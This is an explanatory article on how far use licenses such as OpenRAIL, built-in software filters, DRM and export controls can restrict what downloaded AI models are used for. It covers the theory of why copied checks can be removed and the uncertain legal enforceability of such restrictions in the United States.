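# How well AI behavior can be controlled through software toolchains and use licenses

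## How licenses and toolchains can limit what AI is used for

Developers who give away AI models, or the software that runs them, often want to rule out certain uses, such as surveillance or harassment. They can forbid those uses in a license or build a check into the code. Governments can also use export law to restrict where code and models may go. Under any of these methods, someone who has a full copy of the model or software can still change it and pass it on to people who may never deal with the original developer. How much control remains, and over whom, is partly a question of computing theory and partly one of law, and researchers have begun to gather data on it from real models.

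### Models, weights and the software around them

A present-day AI model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to an input. To run the model, a person needs a framework (a program library, such as PyTorch, that carries out the model's arithmetic) and drivers that let the framework use a graphics chip. Together, these programs make up the toolchain.

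How far a provider can limit a model's use depends largely on who holds the weights. The provider of a hosted model keeps them on its own servers, so every request passes through a machine it controls. An open-weight model is usually understood as one whose weights the public can download, whatever the license says. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, points out that a company running a downloaded model has to handle access controls, usage monitoring and safeguards against inappropriate content itself. Some companies host open-weight models for others, which puts a provider back between the model and its users.

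The vocabulary for describing open models is not settled. On May 29, 2026, the digital ministers of the G7 countries approved a text that treats openness as a spectrum. According to the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software and helped with the text, the ministers reserve "open weights" for models under an open-source license and call other models with published weights "weights available". TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports a survey of 68 models by Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk, who found that the 40 models that were not closed split evenly between the two groups.

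Anyone with the weights can also train them further, which is called fine-tuning, or merge them with another model's to produce a derived model. Chains of derived models form quickly, even within one project. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* describes a version of an image generator that its developers fine-tuned from version 1-2, which they had trained further from version 1-1. A fork is an independently developed copy of a program or model, and whoever makes one may drop any part of the original.

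### Four instruments and their enforcers

A license is permission from a rights holder, who can attach conditions to it and is the only one who enforces them. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) argue for using licenses to restrict harmful uses of AI, but they acknowledge that the licensor has to detect a breach and then sue, or credibly threaten to sue, for breach of contract or infringement. An independent developer with a GitHub page would struggle to do that to a large corporation. They also argue that restrictions can work without a lawsuit, because corporate lawyers review the terms of software before their company adopts it. Restrictions are therefore "likely to be self-enforced to avoid the risk of expensive litigation".

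Unlike a license, a check in the software enforces a limit automatically when someone uses the program. For example, a filter may blank out an explicit picture, or a limiter in a driver may slow a chip down for certain jobs. The check affects even people who have never read a license. The limit lasts as long as the check stays in the program.

Digital rights management (DRM) combines a technical lock with legal protection. In the United States, for example, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 makes it unlawful in many cases to break a lock that protects a copyrighted work. The lock can also be built into a device, where editing the code does not remove it. The GNU Project's *Opposing Digital Rights Mismanagement* gives the example of the TiVo, a television recorder that ran the GNU/Linux operating system. Its owner could get the source code, change it and install the new version,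 as the license allowed, but the machine would not run afterward.

Governments use export controls to forbid the transfer of listed goods, code or technology abroad, or to listed recipients, unless the exporter has a permit. They punish violations whether or not the developer cares about them. Export controls govern where something goes and who receives it, so they limit how it is used only indirectly.

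In practice, licenses and technical controls overlap. A hosted provider that closes a customer's account enforces a contract through its own server, without going to court. States can also act through private licenses. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, contains requirements for terminating licenses. GitHub, which joined a coalition against updates to the act, argued that these requirements conflict with open-source principles. Kühn (2026) rejects this claim in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*.

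### What different licenses require

Permissive licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require little more than keeping the copyright and license notices. People may otherwise use, change and sell the work as they like, and keep their changes secret.

Copyleft licenses, of which the GNU General Public License (GPL) is the main example, require anyone who distributes a changed version of a program to offer it under the same license, with its source code. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* describes copyleft as a rule that redistributors may not add restrictions that would deny others the freedoms they received. The rule doesn't limit what the software is used for, so a company may run GPL software to design weapons.

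Some licenses restrict what AI may be used for. The best-known family is the Responsible AI License, or RAIL. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL as a license that forbids certain applications and requires everyone downstream to impose at least the same prohibitions. The prefix "Open" means that the developer charges nothing and lets others relicense the work as they choose, provided they keep the prohibitions. A final letter shows what the restrictions cover, as in OpenRAIL-M for a model and OpenRAIL-S for source code. Many companies write their own terms instead. Meta's license for its Llama models, as TechTarget describes it, limits commercial use above a certain number of users and forbids using Llama to train competing models.

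RAIL borrows from copyleft the method of passing license terms on to derivative works, as Contractor and colleagues acknowledge, but it uses that method to pass on prohibitions, which conflicts with the GPL. Version 3 of the GPL bars further restrictions, so nobody may add a use restriction to code received under it, whereas Apache 2.0 allows this. When the RAIL Initiative helped write the license for BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, the drafters restricted the model and left the underlying source code under its existing open-source terms.

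### Why such licenses count as neither open nor free

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) lists ten criteria for open source licenses, and a license that restricts use fails at least one of them. Criterion 6 prohibits a license from barring anyone from using a program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. Criterion 5 prohibits discrimination against persons or groups. A license may remind users that export laws exist, but it may not make compliance with them one of its terms.

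The Free Software Foundation, which is behind the GNU Project, reaches the same result from what it calls freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, its founder, Richard Stallman, argues that use restrictions would not work, because a state that tortures people would ignore a license clause against torture and its courts would dismiss the developer's lawsuit. He also argues that restrictions would multiply. If every author of a component banned whatever uses they disliked, nobody could rely on a system made of hundreds of components, and users would turn to proprietary software. He rejects such restrictions in principle too, because he thinks a developer should have no more control over how people use a program than a pen maker has over what people write.

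In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation called Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) nonfree and unethical. In its statement, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, the foundation also said that RAIL does not require developers to release the training data or source code that users would need to control the model themselves.

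These arguments differ in strength. The torture argument concerns the strongest possible violator, so it is little guide to how an ordinary company with a cautious legal department would behave, which is where Contractor and colleagues expect licenses to have an effect. The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the multiplying of restrictions, because Contractor and colleagues also fear a confusing mass of custom licenses and propose standard clauses as the remedy. The pen argument is a judgment about who ought to have power over whom, so evidence about compliance will not settle it.

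Neither definition prohibits a program from including a filter that restricts its use. The GNU Project says that code which rejects certain inputs does not violate freedom 0, because users can remove that code and share the modified version.

### One model, three developers and a user

Suppose a small research group trains an image generator and publishes the weights under an OpenRAIL license that forbids harassment, among other things. The group also publishes a sample script that runs each picture through a safety filter before showing it. Stable Diffusion's developers did much the same in 2022. They used CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) as their license, and their sample script included a safety checker against explicit images and an invisible watermark, according to the project description reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms.

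B, a hobbyist, downloads A's weights, fine-tunes them on drawings in one style, and uploads the new weights without the filter script. Under terms like those of CompVis, B may choose another license as long as it repeats the forbidden uses. Some companies teach their staff this requirement, as SK Telecom does in its *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide*. The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD* is meant for this situation. It includes a list of prohibited uses to match Stable Diffusion's, and states that it is not a free software license for that reason. But the CompVis license doesn't require anyone to keep a filter. It classes the accompanying scripts as "Complementary Material" and exempts their use from the duty to pass on restrictions. B can therefore drop the only part of A's release that could have blocked an image without breaching the license. Losing the license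 label would be a breach, but *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) found in an audit of model repositories that this often happens at this step.

C builds an app on B's model. Users type a description, and C's server runs the model and returns a picture. The license treats this hosting as distribution, so C must also bind its users to the use restrictions. But C has only seen B's page. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that few applications keep the notice of the model they use, even under permissive licenses, which only require keeping a notice.

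Then a user of the app makes degrading pictures of a former colleague and sends them around the office.

| Step | Controls still present | Who knows of them | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A releases the model | Forbidden uses in the license; filter in the sample script | A, and whoever reads A's page | A, by withholding the weights or demanding a signed contract first |
| B publishes a derived model | Forbidden uses, if B copied them; no filter | B, and whoever reads B's page | A, by suing B if the terms are missing; the site that stores the files, by removing them |
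| C launches the app | C's own rules and any filter that C adds; A's forbidden uses, if they got this far | C, for its own rules; perhaps nobody, for A's | C, by screening requests; A, by suing C if it finds out |
| The user misuses the app | The same as in C's app | The user, if they read the terms | C, by closing the account; the colleague or the police, under ordinary law; A, after tracing the picture back through C and B |

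A wrote the rule and would be the one to sue over it, if the law recognizes rights in model weights, which some lawyers doubt. Yet A will probably be the last to hear of the misuse. C could close the user's account the same afternoon, but may not know that A's rule exists. C would not have that power if the app were a download that ran on the user's own computer. A would have had it if A had kept the model on its own servers. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), another audit, makes a related recommendation that rights holders who need downstream compliance add contracts or gated access rather than rely on the label being passed along.

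### Attached, obeyed, effective

Arguments about use restrictions often conflate three questions: whether a restriction stays attached to the work as it changes hands, whether people obey it, and whether it prevents harm. Each needs different evidence. To check whether a restriction stays attached, a researcher can look for the list of forbidden uses in the model pages and terms of service of those who reuse the work, and a program can do the same for a million models. Obedience is much harder to observe because people run downloaded weights on private machines. The use of these licenses had already grown quickly when *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) called for more research on whether they work. Showing that a restriction prevents harm requires knowing what people would have done without it.

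Passing on a license's terms, obeying them and preventing the use they ban don't always go together. C might copy A's terms faithfully, and the user might still break them. B might omit the terms, and C might ban harassment anyway because its payment company requires it. A firm that wants to build a surveillance system could obey A's license by rejecting the model, then build the system with a comparable model released under Apache 2.0.

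## Why a restriction inside copied software can be removed

Hobbyist B in the example above did not have to break any protection, because A's safety filter was a separate script. An author could instead build the check deeper into the program or try to disguise it. Legal scholars and computer scientists were asking how effective this could be long before anyone published the weights of an image generator.

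### Users who can swap out a part

Lessig (1999) argued in *The Limits in Open Code* that software regulates its users. For instance, whether a browser accepts cookies affects how much privacy its user has, regardless of privacy law. A government that wants to change behavior online can therefore order programmers to change the software instead of regulating users directly.

A restriction inside software works as long as users run the program unchanged. With closed code they mostly do, because they get only the machine-readable version and can't easily tell what is in it. Open code comes with its source, so a programmer can find an unwelcome module and replace it. Lessig concluded that as more software becomes open, governments lose some of their power to regulate it through the people who write it.

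Lessig's example came from Peter Harter, formerly a lawyer at the browser company Netscape. The French government had asked Netscape to alter SSL, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, so that the government could read the traffic. Netscape reportedly answered that it could do little. Because it had opened its browser's source code, users could have replaced any French module with one that kept their traffic private. Nobody built the French version, so the story illustrates the argument but doesn't test it. Lessig also acknowledged that SSL was a public standard that Netscape didn't control.

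The argument applies more to some rules than to others. Lessig separates coordinating standards, such as driving on the right, from regulating standards, such as a speed limit. Hardly anyone gains by being the only one to break a coordinating standard, but people may have what Lessig calls a "persistent desire to evade" a regulating one. A file format is a coordinating standard, while a filter that prevents software from drawing certain pictures is closer to a regulating standard, at least for users who want those pictures.

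Lessig was writing about governments, but a developer that voluntarily puts a restriction into open software is in the same position as Netscape, because it controls what goes into its own release but not what others put in theirs.

### One removal can serve everyone

Most users can't edit a program. They don't need to if someone else will do it for them, and this is the main point of Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. The four authors worked at Microsoft and published the paper in 2003 as *The Darknet and the Future of Content Protection*. They were concerned with songs, films and programs, and they made three assumptions:

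1. Some users will get hold of any widely distributed object in a form that they can copy.
2. Users will copy an object if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link users to one another.

Biddle and colleagues argue that any protection system will leak popular material into the darknet, their term for all the networks and habits through which people share files. Only one person needs to defeat the lock, since everyone else can copy the result. The method of defeating it may spread too. They call a system weak if knowledge gained from breaking one copy lets people break all the others, and they observed that people had broken every software copy-protection system deployed up to then. They also considered a proposal to make computers detect marked files and refuse to play them. They thought putting such a detector in software would be "largely meaningless" because a user could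 replace it with other software.

The first assumption takes some arguing for a locked film. For an open-weight model it holds from the start.

Whether a check is worth removing can depend far more on how many people will use the altered program than on how hard the check is to remove. Suppose one expert needs 40 hours to remove a check, and 10,000 people use the altered program. The work comes to about 14 seconds per user. If the developer makes the check ten times harder to remove, the figure is still only about two and a half minutes. But if the expert can share the result with only nine friends, the original 40 hours come to four hours for each of the ten people.

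Biddle and colleagues reached much the same conclusion without the arithmetic. Even sophisticated locks would be ineffective if copies could spread instantly to everyone interested, while even weak locks would be "highly effective" if people shared only within small, isolated groups. Real networks fall somewhere between, and Biddle and colleagues called for measuring how fast files spread through them.

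When a server checks every request, users have no copy of the check to modify. As with copied software, one user may still find a request that gets past the check and tell others, who can then use it without repeating the work. But the provider can fix the one program that everybody uses, and the trick then stops working for all of them. A fix to a downloaded program reaches only those who install the new version.

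Biddle and colleagues saw central servers as the weak point of illegal file sharing, since a rights holder could force the operator to stop. Courts stopped Napster this way, because its users stored the music themselves but relied on the company's central index to find it. A central server also helps an AI provider that wants to control its own users. Model weights that stay on a server fall outside the three assumptions, which concern objects distributed to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users. Biddle and colleagues expressly excluded military and industrial secrets.

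### Hiding the check from whoever holds the copy

An author who has to hand over a copy of a program can try to scramble it, which cryptographers call obfuscation, so that nobody can find the check. Ideally, the scrambled program would be a "virtual black box", meaning that anything a person could efficiently work out from its code could also be worked out by feeding inputs to the original and reading the outputs. If an author could scramble an image generator and its filter together this way, someone with a copy would be no better able to separate them than a customer of a hosted service.

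Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, the full version of a 2001 paper) that no method can do this for all programs. They constructed a family of programs for which scrambling is useless. Anyone who has an efficient program that computes the same function as a member of the family can quickly reconstruct that member's source code. Someone who can only submit inputs and read outputs has practically no chance of reconstructing it, and cannot even guess one particular bit of it noticeably better than chance.

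The proof relies on the fact that one program can take another program's code as input. Imagine a program that returns a secret answer to one secret input and zero to everything else. A second program takes any program as input and tests whether it returns that secret answer to that secret input. Someone who has the code of both, however scrambled, can run the second on the first and get a yes. Someone who can only query them will almost certainly never find the secret input, and so can't tell the first program from one that always returns zero. Barak and colleagues combined the two into a single program and extended the result to more realistic settings.

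The theorem rules out a general-purpose tool that would turn any program into a black box, but it does not prove that people can remove every check. Barak and colleagues call their own counterexample "somewhat contrived", and they leave open whether obfuscation is possible for restricted but useful classes of programs. Other researchers had already found ways to hide very simple programs, such as one that answers yes to exactly one input, much as a password check does. An ordinary filter in open-source software is easy to remove simply because anyone can see its code.

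Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody should be able to tell which one a scrambled version came from. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to achieve this for all programs of reasonable size, provided that four mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), an efficient method of this kind is equivalent to the best possible obfuscation. Even the best possible obfuscation may not protect a given filter, because the definition doesn't guarantee that any particular part of a program stays hidden.

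The technique is also not close to being usable. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, last revised in June 2026, describe it as "far from practical", although they greatly reduce one of its main sources of overhead. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, notes on a podcast interview with the Machina iO team, reports that scrambling a circuit with a 4-bit input, which has only 16 possible values, could take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. The team's 2026 roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, listed programs with at least 64 input bits as a goal for the third quarter. A one-sentence prompt to an image generator is much longer than 64 bits.

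If indistinguishability obfuscation becomes practical, it will also help people remove hidden marks that identify a copy of a program. Barak and colleagues showed that an efficient obfuscator of this kind would strip marks that don't change what the program computes, since scrambling the marked program would make it indistinguishable from a scrambled unmarked one. Their proof doesn't cover marks that slightly alter the program's behavior.

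Hardware can also help protect a restriction. Black-box obfuscation is impossible in software alone, but *HOP* (Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that achieves a strong form of it with the help of secure hardware. The user holds the file but can't inspect everything the machine does with it. The TiVo recorder, which would not run altered software, also depended on its owner not controlling the machine. If someone breaks the protection, a developer can send out new software within days, but people expect to keep a device for years. Biddle and colleagues thought that hardware detectors for marked files would become useless within days of release.

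### The costs that each user still bears

The argument so far is that one capable and willing person can remove a restriction for everyone else. Some people have inferred from this sort of argument that control is hopeless. Lessig (2006) replied to them in *Code v2* that locks are useful even though people can pick them. He compared internet users to cattle behind a wire fence: "Tiny controls, consistently enforced, are enough to direct very large animals." This is an analogy, and he gave no figures for how many users would comply with such controls.

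Lessig did give a reason to expect that many would. Most people can no more change open software than they can change Microsoft Word, so they depend on a community of developers to do it for them. He expected those developers to reject a module that let a government spy on payments, but thought them less likely to disable virus protection or spam filters. If hardly anyone wants a check gone, nobody may ever spend the 40 hours to remove it.

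Suppose somebody does. A user then has reason to switch to the altered program only if

*benefit of removal > share of the expert's work + own effort + lost updates and support + risk of punishment.*

Copying shrinks only the first term on the right. The user still has to learn that the altered version exists, find it, decide whether to trust a stranger's file and install it. If the check is on by default and rarely gets in the way, removing it may not be worth even ten minutes of effort.

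Updates add work for both the expert and the users. If the original developer releases a new version every month and the expert needs five hours to remove the check from each, the expert's work over a year grows from 40 hours to 100, or 36 seconds for each of the 10,000 users. But each user now installs 13 versions, which takes more than two hours at ten minutes each. If the expert is a volunteer who loses interest after six months, users of the fork must choose between a current program with the check and an old one whose security holes nobody is fixing.

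How much this matters depends on the software. A browser needs quick repairs because new attacks appear all the time. A file of weights doesn't need such repairs, so someone content with last year's image generator can keep running an unfiltered copy of it. The toolchain around the weights does need updates, but if the check is a small separate module, the expert may need only a few minutes to remove it from each new version.

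The risk of punishment varies even more from user to user. Biddle and colleagues expected companies to pose less of a threat to sellers than consumers do, because companies mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks. Unlike a teenager with a graphics card, a company has auditors, and employees who might report it.

Theory provides little information about the size of any of these terms. Lessig described his claim about open code as a claim about what is possible, and the 14 seconds come from numbers chosen for illustration. Finding out how many people would remove a particular check requires counting them.

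### When a removable control should still matter

The inequality implies that a removable check should change behavior most among people who gain little from removing it, such as someone who uses a banned feature by accident or on a passing impulse. It should also work on people who would lose something they value by removing it, such as a company that needs the developer's updates and support. The effect should be larger where altered copies are hard to find, and smaller where a rival offers an equally good program without the check. Users can then switch programs instead of removing the check, so the restriction may drive them away. Biddle and colleagues made this point about devices with built-in detectors, which would be less useful to buyers than competing devices without them.

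Developers can also tie a program to something they don't hand over, such as an online account. The control then lies in the account and lasts only as long as users need the account more than they need the freedom to change the program.

How much a removable filter helps also depends on the type of harm. Suppose 1,000 people want to use an image generator for harassment, but only 50 would go to the trouble of finding an unfiltered copy. If each person would do about equal harm, the filter prevents 95 percent of it, which is a good result for something anyone can remove. But if one determined person could harm thousands of others, the filter would stop the less determined people and leave the 50 who pose the main danger.

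Paul Ohm, a legal scholar writing on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, warns against designing every rule around exceptionally skilled people. He calls this habit the "Myth of the Superuser" and says it leads Congress to write overbroad criminal laws, for fear that one such offender will escape through a gap. His warning fits harms that build up from many small acts, but it is weaker when an expert publishes a tool, because others can then use it without the expert's skill.

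## What a use restriction binds in law, and whom

Anyone who has a copy of a model can remove its software checks, so a developer who publishes weights must rely mainly on the license to control how people use them. To enforce the license, the developer needs a claim under copyright or contract law. A copyright claim may apply to anyone who uses the model without permission, while a contract claim may apply to those who agreed to the terms and broke them. Both claims are uncertain when the license covers model weights.

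### The wording of the OpenRAIL licenses

BigScience (2022), the research collaboration that built BLOOM, wrote an OpenRAIL license for AI models in general. The CompVis license for Stable Diffusion, dated four days later, is adapted from it.

BigScience's license forbids 13 uses. Some of the bans add little to existing law, such as those on breaking the law and exploiting minors. Others go further, such as those on using the model to give medical advice and on publishing its output without disclosing that a machine produced it. The license also forbids uses that have the effect of discriminating against a group, even if the user didn't intend to discriminate.

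CompVis kept 11 of the 13 restrictions. It dropped the disclosure rule and the ban on impersonating people without their consent, which BigScience had illustrated with deepfakes. CompVis's license for its image generator therefore lacks the clause that most directly covers faked pictures of real people. The license still forbids users to defame, disparage or harass others, which would cover the pictures of the colleague in the example above.

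Anyone who distributes the model must include these restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in any legal agreement governing its use, give recipients a copy of the license, and require their own users to comply. BigScience defined derived models broadly enough to include a new model trained on the original's output to perform similarly. BigScience claimed no rights in the output itself, but users may not use that output in ways the license forbids.

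Clause 7 lets the licensor restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", update the model electronically or modify its output. A downloaded file of weights contains nothing that would let the licensor do this. The BigCode project, which revised the license for its code-writing model StarCoder, tells users that the model has no built-in mechanism for restricting it. The RAIL Initiative's post introducing the license, *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, still cites clause 7 as an example of what a licensor can do about misuse.

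Clause 7 also required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model. According to the RAIL Initiative, the drafters meant this for critical failures, when everyone would need to switch to a repaired model. Some developers objected that they might have to adopt every new version, even a worse one, and BigCode dropped the requirement.

### The theory behind behavioral licenses

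Contractor and colleagues, who first made their proposal in 2020, base it on the right of intellectual property owners to keep others from using what they own. An owner with that right can also allow use for some purposes and not for others. Software companies already sell licenses for internal use only, or for use in certain countries. Contractor and colleagues wanted developers to use the same method to prevent harm, and they drafted sample clauses from the documentation of real AI systems. For example, the developer of a weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States could forbid its use for forecasts anywhere else, where a wrong storm warning might lead to deaths.

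An unlicensed spelling corrector inside someone's product is harder to detect than an unlicensed photograph on a website, so Contractor and colleagues suggest that a licensor may want to require annual audits or usage reports. A licensor that runs an app store or a cloud service can also cut off a violator. The BigScience license doesn't provide for audits or reports, and developers who publish weights under it have no means of cutting anyone off.

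Vague wording is also a problem. Contractor and colleagues cite the license for JSON, a data format, which requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil", a condition most users can persuade themselves they meet.

The theory assumes that the developer owns what it licenses. Contractor and colleagues acknowledge that a license can grant only what the licensor has the power to grant. If nobody owns the weights, people who already have a copy don't need permission to use it.

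### Whether anyone owns the weights

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that model weights probably have no copyright protection in the United States, where copyright requires a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared prompting an image generator to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, because the machine determines how to carry them out. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to training, since developers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights.

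Weights may also be too functional for copyright. US copyright doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. A developer could reply that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though it is functional and people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code, unlike weights, is mostly a translation of something a programmer wrote.

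A developer might instead claim copyright in the training data as a collection, but developers rarely own the data, the United States has no separate right in databases, and gathering whatever is available on the internet takes little creativity. To extend the claim to the weights, the developer would also have to argue that the model contains its training data, as authors and artists are arguing in their lawsuits against AI companies.

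Developers probably own the copyright in the code that runs the model, the part most likely to be protected, but the OpenRAIL-M licenses leave it largely unrestricted. BigCode, for instance, released its code under Apache 2.0. The licenses instead restrict the use of the weights, which developers may not own. Restricting only the code would achieve little, because users could run the weights with other software.

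Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found no settled precedent on whether copyright protects model weights, and they too consider protection unlikely. Henderson and Lemley analyze American law, but they cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about Canadian and European law.

### When breaking a license infringes copyright

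If a court did recognize copyright in weights, the developer could sue anyone who copied them without permission, including people who never agreed to the license. But courts distinguish between a license's conditions, which limit the permission itself, and its covenants, which are promises the user makes in return for permission. Breaking a condition can be infringement, while breaking a covenant is at most a breach of contract. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that terms in an open-source license were enforceable copyright conditions.

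The BigScience restrictions could be either conditions or promises. The copyright grant is subject to the license's "terms and conditions", which suggests that the restrictions are conditions. But the list of forbidden uses begins with "You agree not to", as a promise would, and the grant is irrevocable. The restrictions in the BigCode version, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement*, are more clearly conditions. That version omits "irrevocable" and makes compliance with the list "a condition to the grants".

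Calling a term a condition may not be enough, though. As Henderson and Lemley summarize *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another federal appeals court required a connection between the condition and the licensor's rights under copyright, such as the rights to copy, adapt and distribute a work. The duty to pass on the restrictions meets this test because it governs distribution. A ban on harassment doesn't obviously meet it, because copyright gives authors no right to stop one person from harassing another. If courts applied this test to model weights, a developer could have a stronger infringement claim against someone who left out the license text than against someone who used the model for harassment.

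### Contracts with people who never agreed

A contract claim doesn't depend on copyright in the same way, but the developer has to show that the other person agreed. According to Henderson and Lemley, most US courts accept that visitors to a website agree to its terms if the site prominently displays a link to them. A click on "I accept" is better evidence of agreement. The official download pages for Meta's Llama models and for Stable Diffusion required this click in 2024, and BigCode also requires users to accept its license before downloading its model.

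People often share copies without this step, uploading models again with the terms changed or missing. Henderson and Lemley found that Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, ran a web page on another company's platform where anyone could use a version of the model without seeing any terms.

Contracts bind only the people who make them. If someone accepts a model's terms and then republishes the model without them, that person has broken a promise, but the next person to download that copy hasn't promised anything. An open license makes this more likely because it invites people to share the model. Courts have sometimes enforced restrictions against people who later acquired a physical object or a piece of software, but Henderson and Lemley report that courts disfavor a party's attempts to control later uses of things it doesn't own.

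An acceptable use policy in a separate document may be weaker still. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, in January 2026. They counted 106 with such a policy, while 61.4 percent of the models had permissive licenses. They excluded Alibaba's Qwen models from the count of policies. Alibaba has published a usage policy for these models, but neither their Hugging Face pages nor their licenses mention it, and most of them are under Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache's broad grant of rights leaves no room for such a policy. Users who have never seen the policy can hardly have agreed to it either.

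### When copyright law overrides a contract

A contract claim may fail even when someone clearly accepted the terms. In the United States, contracts fall under state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts," state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect, because Congress left some things, such as facts and ideas, free for everyone to copy, and companies could undo that choice if website terms could forbid the copying. So if a court rules that copyright doesn't protect a developer's model weights, the developer's contract claim may still be preempted.

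Federal appeals courts disagree about when copyright law preempts a contract claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit reasoned that a contract binds only its parties, unlike a copyright, which applies to everyone, so copyright law almost never overrides a contract. The Second Circuit was more willing to find preemption in a 2022 case. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, and the court held that copyright law preempted its claim because the claim was essentially about copying.

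In 2024 William Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, ruled in a case between the social media company X and Bright Data, which collected and sold public posts. He concluded that X was trying to set up a private copyright system through terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people. He also wrote that state privacy laws would be different because they serve a purpose outside copyright.

That exception may help use restrictions. Henderson and Lemley expect preemption to be the biggest problem for terms that forbid people to train competing models, because such terms control copying and protect a business. Terms against impersonation or malicious code protect people from harm, so a court could more easily distinguish them from disguised copyright. Even these terms might fail if other courts adopted Alsup's reasoning broadly.

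Tying a use restriction more closely to copying strengthens a licensor's infringement claim but makes a contract claim riskier. A ban on harassment has little to do with copying, so it works better as a contract term, but it then binds only people who agreed to it.

### What a successful plaintiff could win

A developer who proves a breach still has to prove a loss. Someone who gives a model away loses no sale when a user breaks the rules, and the harm falls on someone else. Henderson and Lemley doubt that damages would effectively protect the developer's interests. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, a critique of the BigScience license, the lawyer Mitchell warns that the developer may get little more than a court order to stop. Such an order could seriously hurt a company that has built its product on the model, but it does little against an anonymous user with a copy at home.

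Other laws are unlikely to fill the gap. Henderson and Lemley consider a case similar to that of A's safety filter, in which users strip a filter from an image model and make intimate pictures of people without their consent. They doubt that the developer could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court limited that law to people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, and these users already have the whole model. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects digital locks, probably wouldn't help either. In 2024 the Copyright Office took the position that bypassing a model's guardrails is not breaking a lock under the act.

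### Who may enforce the terms

Some of the uncertainty comes from the drafting. Mitchell points out that the BigScience license requires an "enforceable provision" without specifying who may enforce it. He imagines that BigScience releases a model, a company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass him. He can't tell from the text whether he could sue the harasser, whether BigScience could, or whether BigScience could sue the company for doing nothing.

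He also criticizes the sentence requiring distributors to make their users "comply" with the restrictions. Making users *agree* to comply would be safer, because lawyers recognize "agree" as the sign of a contract. In his view, a license meant to fight abuse could require downstream developers to enforce the terms and report suspected violations to the original developer. It could also give the people harmed an explicit right to sue.

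Kate Downing, whose *AI Licensing Can't Balance Open with Responsible* (2023) Henderson and Lemley cite, had also questioned whether such terms are enforceable.

The RAIL drafters' later work answers part of this criticism. In the BigCode version, which dates from May 2023 according to the OECD's *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement*, users agree not to use the model for the listed purposes, and a new clause declares the document to be a contract as well as a license. The drafters also narrowed some restrictions, replacing BigScience's ban on all medical advice with a ban on advice meant to replace a professional's. But the contract is between the user and the licensor, and it doesn't give victims a right to sue or require anyone to enforce the terms.

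Under the RAIL approach, the licensor decides whether to enforce the restrictions. When it introduced the BigScience license, the RAIL Initiative argued that restrictions deter misuse even when nobody is enforcing them, because the licensor could always start. It conceded that this might not be enough for openly released models. It advises licensors to write to the violator first, then ask the site hosting the model to take it down, and go to court only in exceptional cases. A host can remove files without waiting for a court to decide who owns the weights, although copies elsewhere remain.

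### An argument without a test case

All of this is a prediction, since as of December 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms. People had used Stable Diffusion to make intimate images of others without consent, which its terms would prohibit, but no developer had sued them. Henderson and Lemley think this is probably because the legal basis for such a suit is doubtful.

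Their article also suggests another reason AI companies haven't sued. Many of them train on material collected from websites whose terms may forbid it, so they may not want courts to strengthen terms of use, even their own. The absence of lawsuits is therefore weak evidence about what a court would decide.

Legal analysis can't predict how the first court to consider a real model's weights will rule, but it can identify what a plaintiff would have to prove and which terms are most vulnerable. Where the lawsuit is filed could also matter, since a contract claim that survives in Chicago might fail in New York.

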